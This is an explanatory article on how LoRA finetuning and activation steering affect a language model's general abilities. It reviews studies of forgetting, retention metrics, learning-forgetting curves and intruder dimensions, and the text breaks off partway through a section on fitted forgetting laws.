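# How LoRA finetuning erodes general capabilities as training data grows, and how activation steering compares

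## LoRA, activation steering and what it means to lose general ability

Finetuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to add a skill or habit, such as writing Python or declining harmful requests, by training the model on examples of that behaviour. The question here is how training on more examples affects the model's other abilities.

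Finetuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at some of what it could already do. Researchers call this loss forgetting, and the idea goes back to 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on sums involving the number one until it got them all right, then trained it on sums involving two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to zero by the fifteenth. Finetuned language models mostly show partial losses, and Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, reserve the phrase "catastrophic forgetting" for the extreme case.

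Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the best-known kind of parameter-efficient finetuning (PEFT), a family of methods that train a small set of parameters while most or all of the original weights stay frozen, whereas full finetuning trains all of the weights. LoRA can still erode a model's general abilities, although researchers expected it to keep the model close to its original state because it trains so few parameters. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that a LoRA model's average score on unrelated benchmarks fell steadily as the number of training examples grew. The paper compared LoRA with activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal activations while it runs.

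### Weights, activations and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In a typical model with seven billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a web publication on the inner workings of language models, describes each layer as reading from this stream and writing to it by addition.

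LoRA changes a model's weights, while activation steering changes its activations. After training, the weights are the same for every text. Most of them are in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another by multiplication. Activations are the vectors the model computes while processing a text, so they differ from text to text.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices produce a query, a key and a value for every token. The model takes the inner product of a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, converts the results into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix maps the mixture back to the residual stream. Changing the queries or keys therefore changes which earlier tokens the model draws on, while changing the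 values changes what it takes from them. A layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The MLP processes each token separately and holds a large share of the weights.

### The LoRA update

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze a weight matrix W and train a correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is small. The user also chooses the constant α. Dividing α by r means the user doesn't have to retune the other training settings when the rank changes. Luo and colleagues used α = 32 and r = 16, so BA is multiplied by 2.

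A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At r = 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports 0.70 billion trained parameters when LoRA covers all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256. The count is proportional to r, so at rank 16 it would be roughly 44 million, about half a percent of the model.

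Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Hugging Face, whose library is widely used for LoRA, calls this a "no-op" in its documentation. Each training step then adjusts A and B to reduce the error on the training examples.

The low rank limits the kinds of change LoRA can make. For an input vector x, the correction first computes Ax, which is only r numbers, and then builds its output from those. At rank 16, the correction can respond to 16 directions of the input and ignores the rest. The rank does not limit the size of the changes, because the entries of A and B can keep growing for as long as training pushes them.

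Freezing W also doesn't protect the abilities stored in it, at least while the adapter (the trained pair of matrices) is in use, because every input then goes through W'. This includes a history question put to a model finetuned on Python. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA restores the original weights, so any loss is reversible.

LoRA can be applied to any of the weight matrices, and the usual choice has changed over time. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Training 18 million parameters in GPT-3, they got 73.7% on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, by adapting the query and value matrices, against 71.4% for query and key. Biderman and colleagues describe adapting every matrix in both attention and the MLP as best practice by 2024. Thinking Machines found that the MLP matters most. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on the attention matrices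 alone at rank 256 learned less well than LoRA on the MLP alone at rank 128, with about the same number of trained parameters. Luo and colleagues adapted only the query and key matrices. Two papers on LoRA may therefore have trained very different parts of the model, and a result about forgetting from one may not hold for the other.

### The steering update

Steering adds a vector to the activations at a chosen place in the model:

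h' = h + λv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector and λ is the steering strength. The usual recipe for v is a mean difference, and Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, give a clear version of it. They start from two-option questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents to the change; agreeing counts as corrigible, that is, open to correction. They run the model on the question with the letter of the corrigible answer at the end, run it again with the other letter, and record the residual stream at that letter in one layer. Subtracting the second recording from the first gives one difference. The average of the differences over the whole set of pairs is v:

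v = average over pairs of [h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, answer without it)]

The question is identical within a pair, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. At inference, they add λv to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt. A negative λ steers the model away from the behaviour. Other researchers add the vector elsewhere, such as Luo and colleagues, who add it to the queries inside attention.

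Steering adds the same vector λv for every input, unless a separate rule switches it on and off. LoRA's correction BAx depends on the input x, so in principle training can find a correction that is large on the target task and small elsewhere. Ordinary finetuning does nothing to encourage small corrections on other inputs, and only experiments can show whether they occur.

LoRA learns by gradient steps. Each step runs the model forward on some examples, works backward to find how each trained parameter affects the error, and adjusts A and B. Computing a mean-difference vector requires only the forward runs. Panickssery and colleagues report that finetuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples took 10 minutes on two GPUs, while producing a steering vector took under five minutes on one.

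Researchers still have to choose the strength λ separately. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure as a grid search, in which researchers generate answers at a range of strengths, have people or another model grade them, and keep the strength that scores best. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers reduced the quality of the text, so they capped the range. Values of λ are not comparable across papers because the length of v differs. Hsu and colleagues scale v to length one, whereas a plain mean difference keeps its original length, so a strength of 2 can have a small effect in one experiment and a large effect in another.

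In activation steering, averaging over more pairs gives a less noisy estimate of the same direction but does not make the steering stronger, because λ sets its strength. With LoRA, more data usually means more training steps, and each step changes the weights again. Steering is therefore likely to damage general ability as λ rises, and LoRA as training continues.

Equal numbers of examples may not provide equal information either. Hsu and colleagues extract their steering vectors from prompts, typically 200 per task, each with a single label for whether the concept is present. Their LoRA models learn from 10 written completions, in which every token is a training signal. The labels are much easier to collect, and it is hard to say how many of them provide as much information as one completion.

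### Examples, epochs and update steps

"More data" can mean several things for LoRA. The training set size N is the number of distinct examples. An epoch is one pass over all of them. An update step is one adjustment of the trained parameters, which the computer makes after processing a batch of examples. The three are tied together:

update steps = N × epochs ÷ batch size

With a batch size of 20, training on 1,000 examples for 8 epochs takes 400 steps (50 per epoch), and so does training on 8,000 examples for 1 epoch. If the examples are about the same length, the two runs use about the same amount of compute, and a graph with steps on the horizontal axis would put both at 400. The graph wouldn't show that the second run learned from eight times as many examples, while the first repeated each of its examples eight times.

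The two runs may well cause different amounts of forgetting. They should cause similar amounts if forgetting depends mainly on how long training keeps changing the weights, but not if it depends on how varied the examples are or whether the model memorises them. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that varies one quantity while holding another fixed, which most experiments don't do.

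When Biderman and colleagues finetune on questions and answers, they train for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs on the same dataset, so N stays fixed while repetition and the number of steps increase. When they train on raw text, they instead increase the data from 0.25 to 20 billion tokens, almost all of them new to the run (the mathematics text starts to repeat after 14.7 billion). Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, makes a single pass over fresh examples in batches of 32 for 260 steps, or 8,320 examples in total. Each step adds 32 new examples, so N and the number of steps increase together, and this design cannot separate their effects. N is also easy to misread across papers, because Kalajdzievski uses it for update steps and Luo and colleagues use it for training examples.

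Most of this does not apply to a mean-difference steering vector v. Computing v involves no update steps, and counting every pair eight times does not change the average, so only distinct examples can change v.

### Measuring what remains

Retention is how much of the original model's general ability remains, the opposite of forgetting. Researchers measure it in roughly three ways: testing the model on general benchmarks, computing its loss on general text, or checking how closely its outputs still match the original model's.

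Benchmark accuracy is the most common. Some names recur:

- MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects across science, technology, the humanities and the social sciences.
- ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, has multiple-choice science questions at school level, and most papers use its harder part, ARC-Challenge. (Kalajdzievski spells the name out as "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus", which is a different test, but cites the science questions.)
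- HellaSwag describes an everyday event and offers several continuations, of which the model must pick the most plausible.
- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school mathematics word problems, and the model has to write out a solution.
- TruthfulQA has questions that invite a common misconception. In steering papers it is often the behaviour under training, so a rise there is the aim of the exercise and no sign of retention.

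Biderman and colleagues average scores on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Steering papers call this kind of average "utility"; Luo and colleagues compute it from ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K and a test of following instructions. *InstructReplay* (2026) averages the decline on five benchmarks, including MMLU, and counts any improvement as zero. This prevents a gain in coding from hiding a loss in general knowledge, but it also biases the measure of forgetting slightly upward, because random rises in score no longer offset random drops.

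Accuracy on a benchmark can barely change even when many individual answers do. If finetuning turns 100 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by only one percentage point, though 190 outcomes have changed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the two kinds of change separately and subtracts the changes expected from guessing alone. The correction assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer, so with four options it makes one lucky guess for every three wrong ones. A model that gets 30% of the questions wrong has therefore probably guessed another 10% correctly. If it also gets 30% wrong after finetuning, chance accounts for 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, of all questions going from right to wrong. In the example above, that would be 30 of the 100.

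The format of a benchmark also affects how much ability a model appears to have lost. The three benchmarks that Biderman and colleagues use to measure forgetting don't require the model to write anything. They are scored by which of the offered answers the model gives the highest probability, so a model that has become worse at writing long, coherent answers could still do well. GSM8K can underestimate a model's ability, because a program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and the model may lose points just for setting out its solutions differently.

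A low score also does not prove that a model has lost an ability. French describes early experiments in which networks that had apparently forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, which suggests that they had retained much of it in some form, though later work found cases where they had not. Conversely, *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out that a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in its performance.

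Loss on general text avoids the narrowness of benchmarks. The researcher takes ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles, and averages −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. (Perplexity is the exponential of this average.) Every token contributes, so the loss can reveal changes well before they are large enough to alter a benchmark answer. But many tokens are easy to predict, and better predictions on one kind of text can offset worse ones on another, just as with accuracy. The loss may also rise because the model has picked up the style of its finetuning data, even if its abilities are intact. And if the model gets a few points worse at multi-step arithmetic, the loss may barely change on text that contains none.

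Both of these compare the model with a right answer, or with the text as somebody wrote it. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of models compressed to save memory, calls accuracy and perplexity capability metrics, and sets them apart from distance metrics, which compare the altered model with the original. The simplest distance metric is the share of answers that flip between right and wrong, 19% in the example of 1,000 questions. A finer one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

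KL = Σ p log(p/q)

In this formula, p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the altered model's, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The sum is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Kalajdzievski uses a related measure, the finetuned model's cross-entropy against the original model's predictions, arguing that accuracy and ordinary loss can look stable while the predictions shift. This cross-entropy is above zero even for an unaltered model, because the model gives its own predictions a probability below one.

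Agreement with the original model doesn't show whether a change was for the better. It falls when finetuning corrects one of the original's mistakes and also when it introduces a new one. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that KL divergence tracks how much two models disagree but reveals little about the direction. *Forgetting is Everywhere* makes much the same distinction in general terms, arguing that a justified change of belief should not count as forgetting. For example, a model finetuned on recent news should disagree with the original about who holds an office that has since changed hands.

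Studies also measure forgetting differently, which limits how far their results can be combined. Biderman and colleagues report it as a fall in accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, while Kalajdzievski reports it as a rise in cross-entropy on encyclopedia text. Both used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, but no formula yet converts one figure into the other.

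## Llama 2 trained on code and mathematics: LoRA against full finetuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* is a common starting point for arguments about how much LoRA forgets. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using both LoRA and full finetuning, and measured what each version had learned and lost after different amounts of training. The model dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards, so the patterns matter more than the scores. Other researchers have reused the set-up and, in one case, the trained models.

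### The design

The training data came in two forms. Continued pretraining uses raw text, here up to 20 billion tokens of either Python files from GitHub or web pages about mathematics. Instruction finetuning uses pairs of a request and a good response. For code, Biderman and colleagues used about 110,000 programming tasks (73 million tokens), which GPT-4 had made progressively harder. For mathematics, they used 395,000 problems with solutions (103 million tokens), which GPT-3.5 had helped produce by varying the training questions of two benchmarks. They later tested the models on one of these benchmarks, GSM8K, so these models had trained on questions similar to the test questions.

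In each case they compared full finetuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They applied LoRA to every weight matrix in attention and the MLP and set α to twice the rank, so the correction was 2BA at every rank.

They measured how well the model learned code with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The model writes 50 programs for each problem, and the score is the share that pass the problem's tests. For mathematics, they used the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. The retention scores below are their averages over HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande.

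They also tried a range of learning rates for each method. The learning rate is the number that scales every update step. If it is too low, the model barely learns, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. They compared the rates by score on the target task and did not consider retention, which later critics criticized.

For the instruction data, they trained a separate model for each length, from 1 to 16 epochs. For raw text, they did one long run of 20 billion tokens. To get a finished model at a shorter length, they took a copy saved four-fifths of the way to that length and trained it the rest of the way while lowering the learning rate to zero.

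### How much the models forgot

These are the retention scores for continued pretraining, by billions of tokens:

| Method | Code, 0.25 | Code, 4 | Code, 20 | Maths, 0.25 | Maths, 4 | Maths, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.635 | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.637 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.646 | 0.639 | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.627 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.617 | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.616 |
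| Full finetuning | 0.625 | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.634 | 0.629 | 0.618 |

And these are the scores for instruction finetuning, by number of epochs:

| Method | Code, 1 | Code, 4 | Code, 16 | Maths, 1 | Maths, 4 | Maths, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.653 | 0.652 | 0.609 | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.596 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.608 | 0.568 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.655 | 0.631 | 0.517 | 0.613 | 0.599 | 0.567 |
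| Full finetuning | 0.595 | 0.512 | 0.414 | 0.598 | 0.590 | 0.559 |

Biderman and colleagues plot the original model's score as a line but don't give the number. It is probably close to LoRA's scores after 0.25 billion tokens, which are around 0.64.

Finetuning on code did the most damage. After 20 billion tokens of Python, full finetuning scored 0.545 and LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.617. After 16 epochs of code instructions, full finetuning scored 0.414 and LoRA at rank 64 scored 0.510 (0.509 in the paper's main text). Random guessing would get about 0.33 on this average, because HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge offer four options and WinoGrande offers two. Full finetuning on code instructions therefore erased roughly three quarters of the model's original margin above chance, while LoRA at rank 64 erased a bit over 40%.

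The methods hardly differ in mathematics. At epoch 16, full finetuning scores 0.559 and LoRA at rank 256 scores 0.567. For the mathematical web pages, Biderman and colleagues compare LoRA's 0.616 at 20 billion tokens with full finetuning's 0.613 at 16 billion. At 20 billion tokens, full finetuning scores 0.618, and its lead of 0.002 over LoRA is probably noise. They note that these web pages are mostly ordinary English sentences, which would help explain why neither method caused much forgetting.

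Rank works roughly as a dial. Rank 16 nearly always retains the most, and ranks 64 and 256 move towards full finetuning.

### New tokens and repeated examples

The pretraining runs mostly add new tokens, while the instruction runs repeat the same examples. LoRA caused no visible loss in its first pass over the code instructions, after which all three ranks scored between 0.652 and 0.655. The whole loss came later, when the model trained on examples it had already seen. At rank 64, the score was still 0.651 after two epochs, then fell to 0.632 after four, 0.580 after eight and 0.510 after sixteen.

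The instruction runs can't show whether repetition itself causes the damage, because each extra pass also adds update steps, and Biderman and colleagues have no run that takes the same number of steps on fresh instructions. The pretraining runs can't settle the question either. LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.517 after sixteen epochs of code instructions (1.16 billion tokens) and 0.643 after 1 billion tokens of raw Python, but the instruction run used a very different kind of text and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the pretraining run.

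The number of steps alone cannot explain the difference either, because training on code instructions did more harm in fewer steps than pretraining did. Each pretraining step processed 192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so 20 billion tokens took about 25,400 steps. Sixteen epochs of code instructions, at 192 examples per step, took at most about 9,200 steps.

Repeating the same data for many epochs also often didn't help. In mathematics, full finetuning reached its best GSM8K score, 0.642, after four epochs. The score had dropped to 0.599 by epoch 16, so the last twelve epochs made the model worse at both the new task and the old ones.

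### The learning-forgetting curve

A retention score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model learned. LoRA at rank 16 forgot little over 20 billion tokens of mathematical text, ending with a retention score of 0.637, but its GSM8K score did not improve after the first quarter-billion tokens, when it was 0.162, and ended at 0.158. After the same 20 billion tokens, LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.202 on GSM8K and full finetuning scored 0.293. In code, the HumanEval scores after 20 billion tokens were 0.162 for rank 16, 0.224 for rank 256 and 0.263 for full finetuning.

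Biderman and colleagues therefore plot the learning score on the vertical axis and the retention score on the horizontal, with one dot for each trained model. Connecting a method's dots in order of training length gives its learning-forgetting curve. The curve generally rises to the left, because a model that trains for longer learns more and retains less. If one method's curve lies above and to the right of another's, the first method produces more learning for the same amount of forgetting.

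Picking out pairs of models from their results gives a feel for the curves:

| Training data | Method | Amount | Learning score | Retention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | Full finetuning | 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Code, raw text | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| Code, instructions | Full finetuning | 8 epochs | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Code, instructions | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 epochs | 0.498 | 0.631 |
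| Maths, raw text | Full finetuning | 4 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.629 |
| Maths, raw text | LoRA, rank 256 | 16 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |
| Maths, instructions | Full finetuning | 2 epochs | 0.641 | 0.599 |
| Maths, instructions | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 epochs | 0.625 | 0.599 |

On code, LoRA forgets less than full finetuning at the same level of programming skill. With raw Python, LoRA needed five times as much data to reach the same HumanEval score, but still forgot less. The difference is large with code instructions, where a LoRA model and a fully finetuned model write programs equally well, but the LoRA model scores 0.631 on retained general capabilities, compared with 0.446 for the fully finetuned model.

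In mathematics, full finetuning did better than LoRA, most clearly on raw text, where it learned more and forgot less with a quarter of the tokens. On instruction data, the evidence for full finetuning is weaker than the table suggests. LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.607 on both measures after two epochs, which beats full finetuning after one epoch (0.604 and 0.598). Full finetuning is better only for gaining the last point or two on GSM8K. Biderman and colleagues say the differing patterns make it hard to conclude that the two methods have fundamentally different trade-offs.

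"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" suggests that the subject matters because word problems in English are closer to the model's pretraining data than code is. With full finetuning, the model might then learn mathematics quickly, before its other capabilities change much, while code would require bigger changes to the weights.

The learning rates may also be part of the explanation. On raw Python, both methods used 10⁻⁵, while on raw mathematics LoRA's rate was four times that of full finetuning. On instructions, LoRA's rate was two to four times that of full finetuning for code, and five to ten times for mathematics. So in both kinds of training, LoRA had the better trade-off in code, where its learning rate was lower relative to that of full finetuning. With only two subjects, this could easily be a coincidence.

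Most people who use LoRA train on more than one subject. Biderman and colleagues also tested Tülu-v2-mix, a mixture of about 326,000 conversations, mathematics problems, code and other tasks. LoRA roughly matched full finetuning on chat quality, as Thinking Machines later found for typical post-training data more broadly. Forgetting was mild. After two epochs, full finetuning had the best retention score, 0.660 against 0.649 to 0.653 for LoRA. Only by the sixth epoch did LoRA retain more, as usual, with scores of 0.657 at rank 16 and 0.629 at rank 256, against 0.621 for full finetuning.

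### Does LoRA forget less only because it learns less?

A model will forget very little if training hardly changes it, as happened with LoRA at rank 16 on the mathematical web pages. LoRA's better retention could therefore be just a side effect of weaker learning.

The code-instruction models are some evidence against this, since LoRA at rank 256 matched full finetuning on HumanEval. Biderman and colleagues also tried restraining full finetuning on the same data with two standard methods, weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and attention dropout (which randomly switches off parts of attention during training). With either method, the model forgot about as much as it did under plain full finetuning. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as these models and forgot less.

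Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) addressed the objection in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* by comparing models with equal scores on the new task. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small older model, on six classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They measured forgetting by the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text. Full finetuning caused more forgetting than LoRA on all six tasks.

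LoRA matched the accuracy of full finetuning more closely on some tasks than on others. On MNLI, the sentence task, full finetuning scored 87.5% and the LoRA models scored 86.8% to 87.4%. On WinoGrande, full finetuning scored 65.8% and LoRA at rank 64 scored 62.1%. Shuttleworth and colleagues report the same pattern of forgetting for Llama-2-7B, but they used models that Biderman's group had trained and released, so their result is not independent confirmation.

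They also found an exception when they trained LoRA at rank 8 on MNLI with a range of learning rates. The models reached similar accuracy but forgot very different amounts, and those trained at the higher rates forgot more than with full finetuning. Setting α to 8 for every rank, instead of twice the rank as in the main runs, also increased forgetting with little effect on accuracy. In these experiments, LoRA forgot less than full finetuning for the same amount of learning, but this advantage depended on the settings.

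### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues traced some of LoRA's forgetting to a particular kind of change in the weights. Their tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along one direction (v) and produces an output along one direction (u), scaled by a strength σ. The directions are called singular vectors and the strengths singular values. The pieces with the largest σ have the most influence on what the matrix does.

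They decomposed each matrix before and after finetuning and compared the output directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. After full finetuning, nearly every strong direction had a close match in the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions matched nothing. They call these intruder dimensions. Formally, a singular vector y of the finetuned matrix is an intruder if

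maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the original singular vectors and ε is a threshold. They usually counted intruders among the ten strongest directions, and the pattern held over a wide range of thresholds.

A vector can be unlike every xᵢ, even though the xᵢ together cover the whole space, because it can have a small component along each of them. With 4,096 directions, an evenly spread vector has a cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each.

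A low-rank update naturally produces intruders. Adding λvvᵀ to W, where v is a random vector and λ is larger than any existing singular value, introduces a direction that is nearly at right angles to all the old ones and has the largest singular value. LoRA confines everything it learns to r directions, so some of them can become very strong, while full finetuning spreads its changes out. Biderman and colleagues estimated that, after only 0.25 billion tokens of full finetuning on Python, accounting for 90% of the change takes 10 to 100 times as many directions as the usual LoRA ranks provide. Consistent with this, Shuttleworth and colleagues found no intruders in a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics with LoRA at rank 2,048.

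More intruders went with more forgetting. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 across the RoBERTa runs on MNLI and 0.59 across the Llama 2 models, while the number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. To test for causation, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix after training and left everything else alone:

| Model | Intruder's remaining strength | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
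|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, rank 8 | 70% | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| Llama 2, maths, rank 256 | 30% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama 2, maths, rank 16 | 30% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama 2, code, rank 64 | 70% | +0.3% | −4.3% |

In the RoBERTa models, shrinking a neighbouring direction from the original matrix instead of an intruder made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that intruders are harmful. The size of the effect varies a lot, though, and shrinking the intruders had a serious downside for the rank-16 mathematics model.

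Intruders also can't be the main reason finetuned models forget, because full finetuning produces almost none and forgets more in most of these comparisons. Full finetuning must cause forgetting some other way, perhaps through many small changes to directions the model already uses.

In a side experiment, they trained RoBERTa on larger and larger portions of MNLI. At rank 8, the number of intruder dimensions increased with more data, up to a point, while at rank 1 it stayed roughly the same. They kept the training recipe fixed, so a larger portion also meant more update steps, and we again can't tell which of the two mattered.

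When they trained RoBERTa on the six tasks one after another, the result reversed. LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full finetuning, and the lowest ranks did worst. After each task they merged BA into the weights and started a new adapter, and each adapter added its own intruder dimensions. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the opposite from a similar experiment. When BERT, a similar model to RoBERTa, was trained on four tasks in a row, average forgetting was 19.9% for full finetuning and 0.6% for LoRA.

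Different learning rates probably explain much of this disagreement. Pandey used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, which is very low for LoRA, and LoRA's final average accuracy was only 59.5%, against 64.5% for full finetuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues used a rate 15 times as high for rank-8 LoRA as for full finetuning. Pandey's LoRA may have learned too little to overwrite anything, as the sceptic originally argued.

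### An equal-learning comparison that found no advantage

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, also compared LoRA with full finetuning, and found that LoRA's advantage disappeared when both methods had learned the same amount. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, MedQA (medical questions) and CSQA (common sense). They then trained it only on the questions it got wrong. They counted a question as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right, and as forgotten if it changed from right to wrong.

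| Benchmark | Full: learned | Full: forgot | LoRA: learned | LoRA: forgot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 168 (24.8%) | 188 (21.4%) | 168 (24.8%) | 176 (20.1%) |
| MedQA | 191 (27.1%) | 264 (46.5%) | 193 (27.4%) | 286 (50.4%) |
| ARC-Challenge | 104 (32.1%) | 88 (9.3%) | 104 (32.1%) | 79 (8.4%) |
| CSQA | 86 (31.6%) | 163 (19.8%) | 86 (31.6%) | 164 (19.9%) |

Across the four rows, the model learned 549 questions and forgot 703 with full finetuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with LoRA. Both methods left it with 154 fewer right answers in total than it started with.

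Here the forgotten questions come from the same benchmark as the new ones and have the same format, whereas Biderman's and Shuttleworth's groups looked at unrelated tests or general text. This could matter because anything that shifts how the model picks an option directly affects the forgotten questions. LoRA might protect abilities far from the training data but fail to protect those close to it.

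"Learning" is also measured narrowly here, on the same questions the model trained on for 25 epochs. When Yang and colleagues held back half of the MMLU questions the model had got wrong, full finetuning on the other half corrected only 7.3% of the held-back questions, so much of the 24.8% in the table is likely to be memorisation.

Some of the forgetting is probably the loss of lucky guesses. The model got 704 four-option MedQA questions wrong, which implies that about 235 of its 568 correct answers were guesses, and almost any change to the model would lose many of them. This inflates the measured forgetting for both methods, so it doesn't explain the tie, but it could hide a modest difference in how much knowledge each one destroyed.

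For the LoRA comparison, Yang and colleagues updated the weights with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an optimiser few people use to finetune language models. In the same paper, switching from SGD to the more common Adam optimiser for full finetuning on MMLU nearly quadrupled the number of questions learned, from 168 to 647, while the number forgotten rose only from 188 to 203. They did not try LoRA with Adam, and they applied LoRA, at rank 16, only to the attention matrices.

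The experiment shows that a low-rank update does not automatically protect against forgetting. It is weaker evidence about the usual case, in which someone trains LoRA with Adam on one task and wants to preserve the model's performance on unrelated ones.

### How much depends on the learning rate

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) also trained Llama-2-7B on Biderman's mathematics instructions, but compared the methods differently. They trained for one epoch at four learning rates per method, saved copies of the model along the way, and plotted every copy on the learning-forgetting graph. For each method, they kept only the outer edge of the points, which shows the best retention the method achieved at each level of learning.

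Full finetuning beat LoRA on this test. For any LoRA model, there was a fully finetuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Keeping only the learning rate that was best for the new task reproduced the earlier result, because full finetuning learns more and forgets more at that rate. At a lower rate, it also learns less and forgets less, with a better tradeoff between the two than LoRA.

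Liu and colleagues also used a different optimiser, AdamW, the variant of Adam used to pretrain Llama 2, whereas Biderman and colleagues had used LionW. The newer paper's central claim is that a model forgets least when it is finetuned with the same optimiser used to pretrain it. In its tests on GPT-2, models finetuned with SGD forgot far more than models finetuned with AdamW for the same amount of learning, which is another reason to be careful with the tie that Yang's group found.

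Learning rates can matter this much even within a single method. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, but did not compare the results with LoRA. Lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points, or about one of the test's 97 questions, and kept the score on a set of older abilities 9.27 points higher. Those 9.27 points are nearly as large as the gap between LoRA and full finetuning after 16 epochs of code instructions, and much larger than any gap in mathematics.

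Choosing settings only by the score on the new task therefore makes full finetuning look more destructive than it has to be. It is still unclear how much of LoRA's lead in code would remain with a fairer choice of settings, because Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, where full finetuning was already slightly ahead.

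## A fitted law for forgetting as LoRA training continues

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting at a handful of points in each run, whereas Kalajdzievski fitted formulas to forgetting over the course of training. The formulas use a LoRA model's finetuning loss, or its rank and the number of update steps, to predict how much it forgets. Kalajdzievski concluded that with ordinary finetuning, neither stopping early nor changing the rank can avoid forgetting. The formulas fit Kalajdzievski's own LoRA runs closely, but later experiments with other learning rates suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

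### Agreement with the original model

Kalajdzievski finetuned Llama 2 7B chat, which Meta had already trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. The LoRA adapters covered every attention and MLP weight matrix, at ranks 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. Training ran for 260 steps with a batch size of 32 for each combination of rank and dataset. There were two datasets: OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which represents learning new reasoning skills, and a collection of web news from September 2023, after the model's pretraining, which represents learning new facts.

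The forgetting score comes from a third text, a test set of encyclopedia articles called WikiText-103:

L_f = average of −log p′(ŷ)

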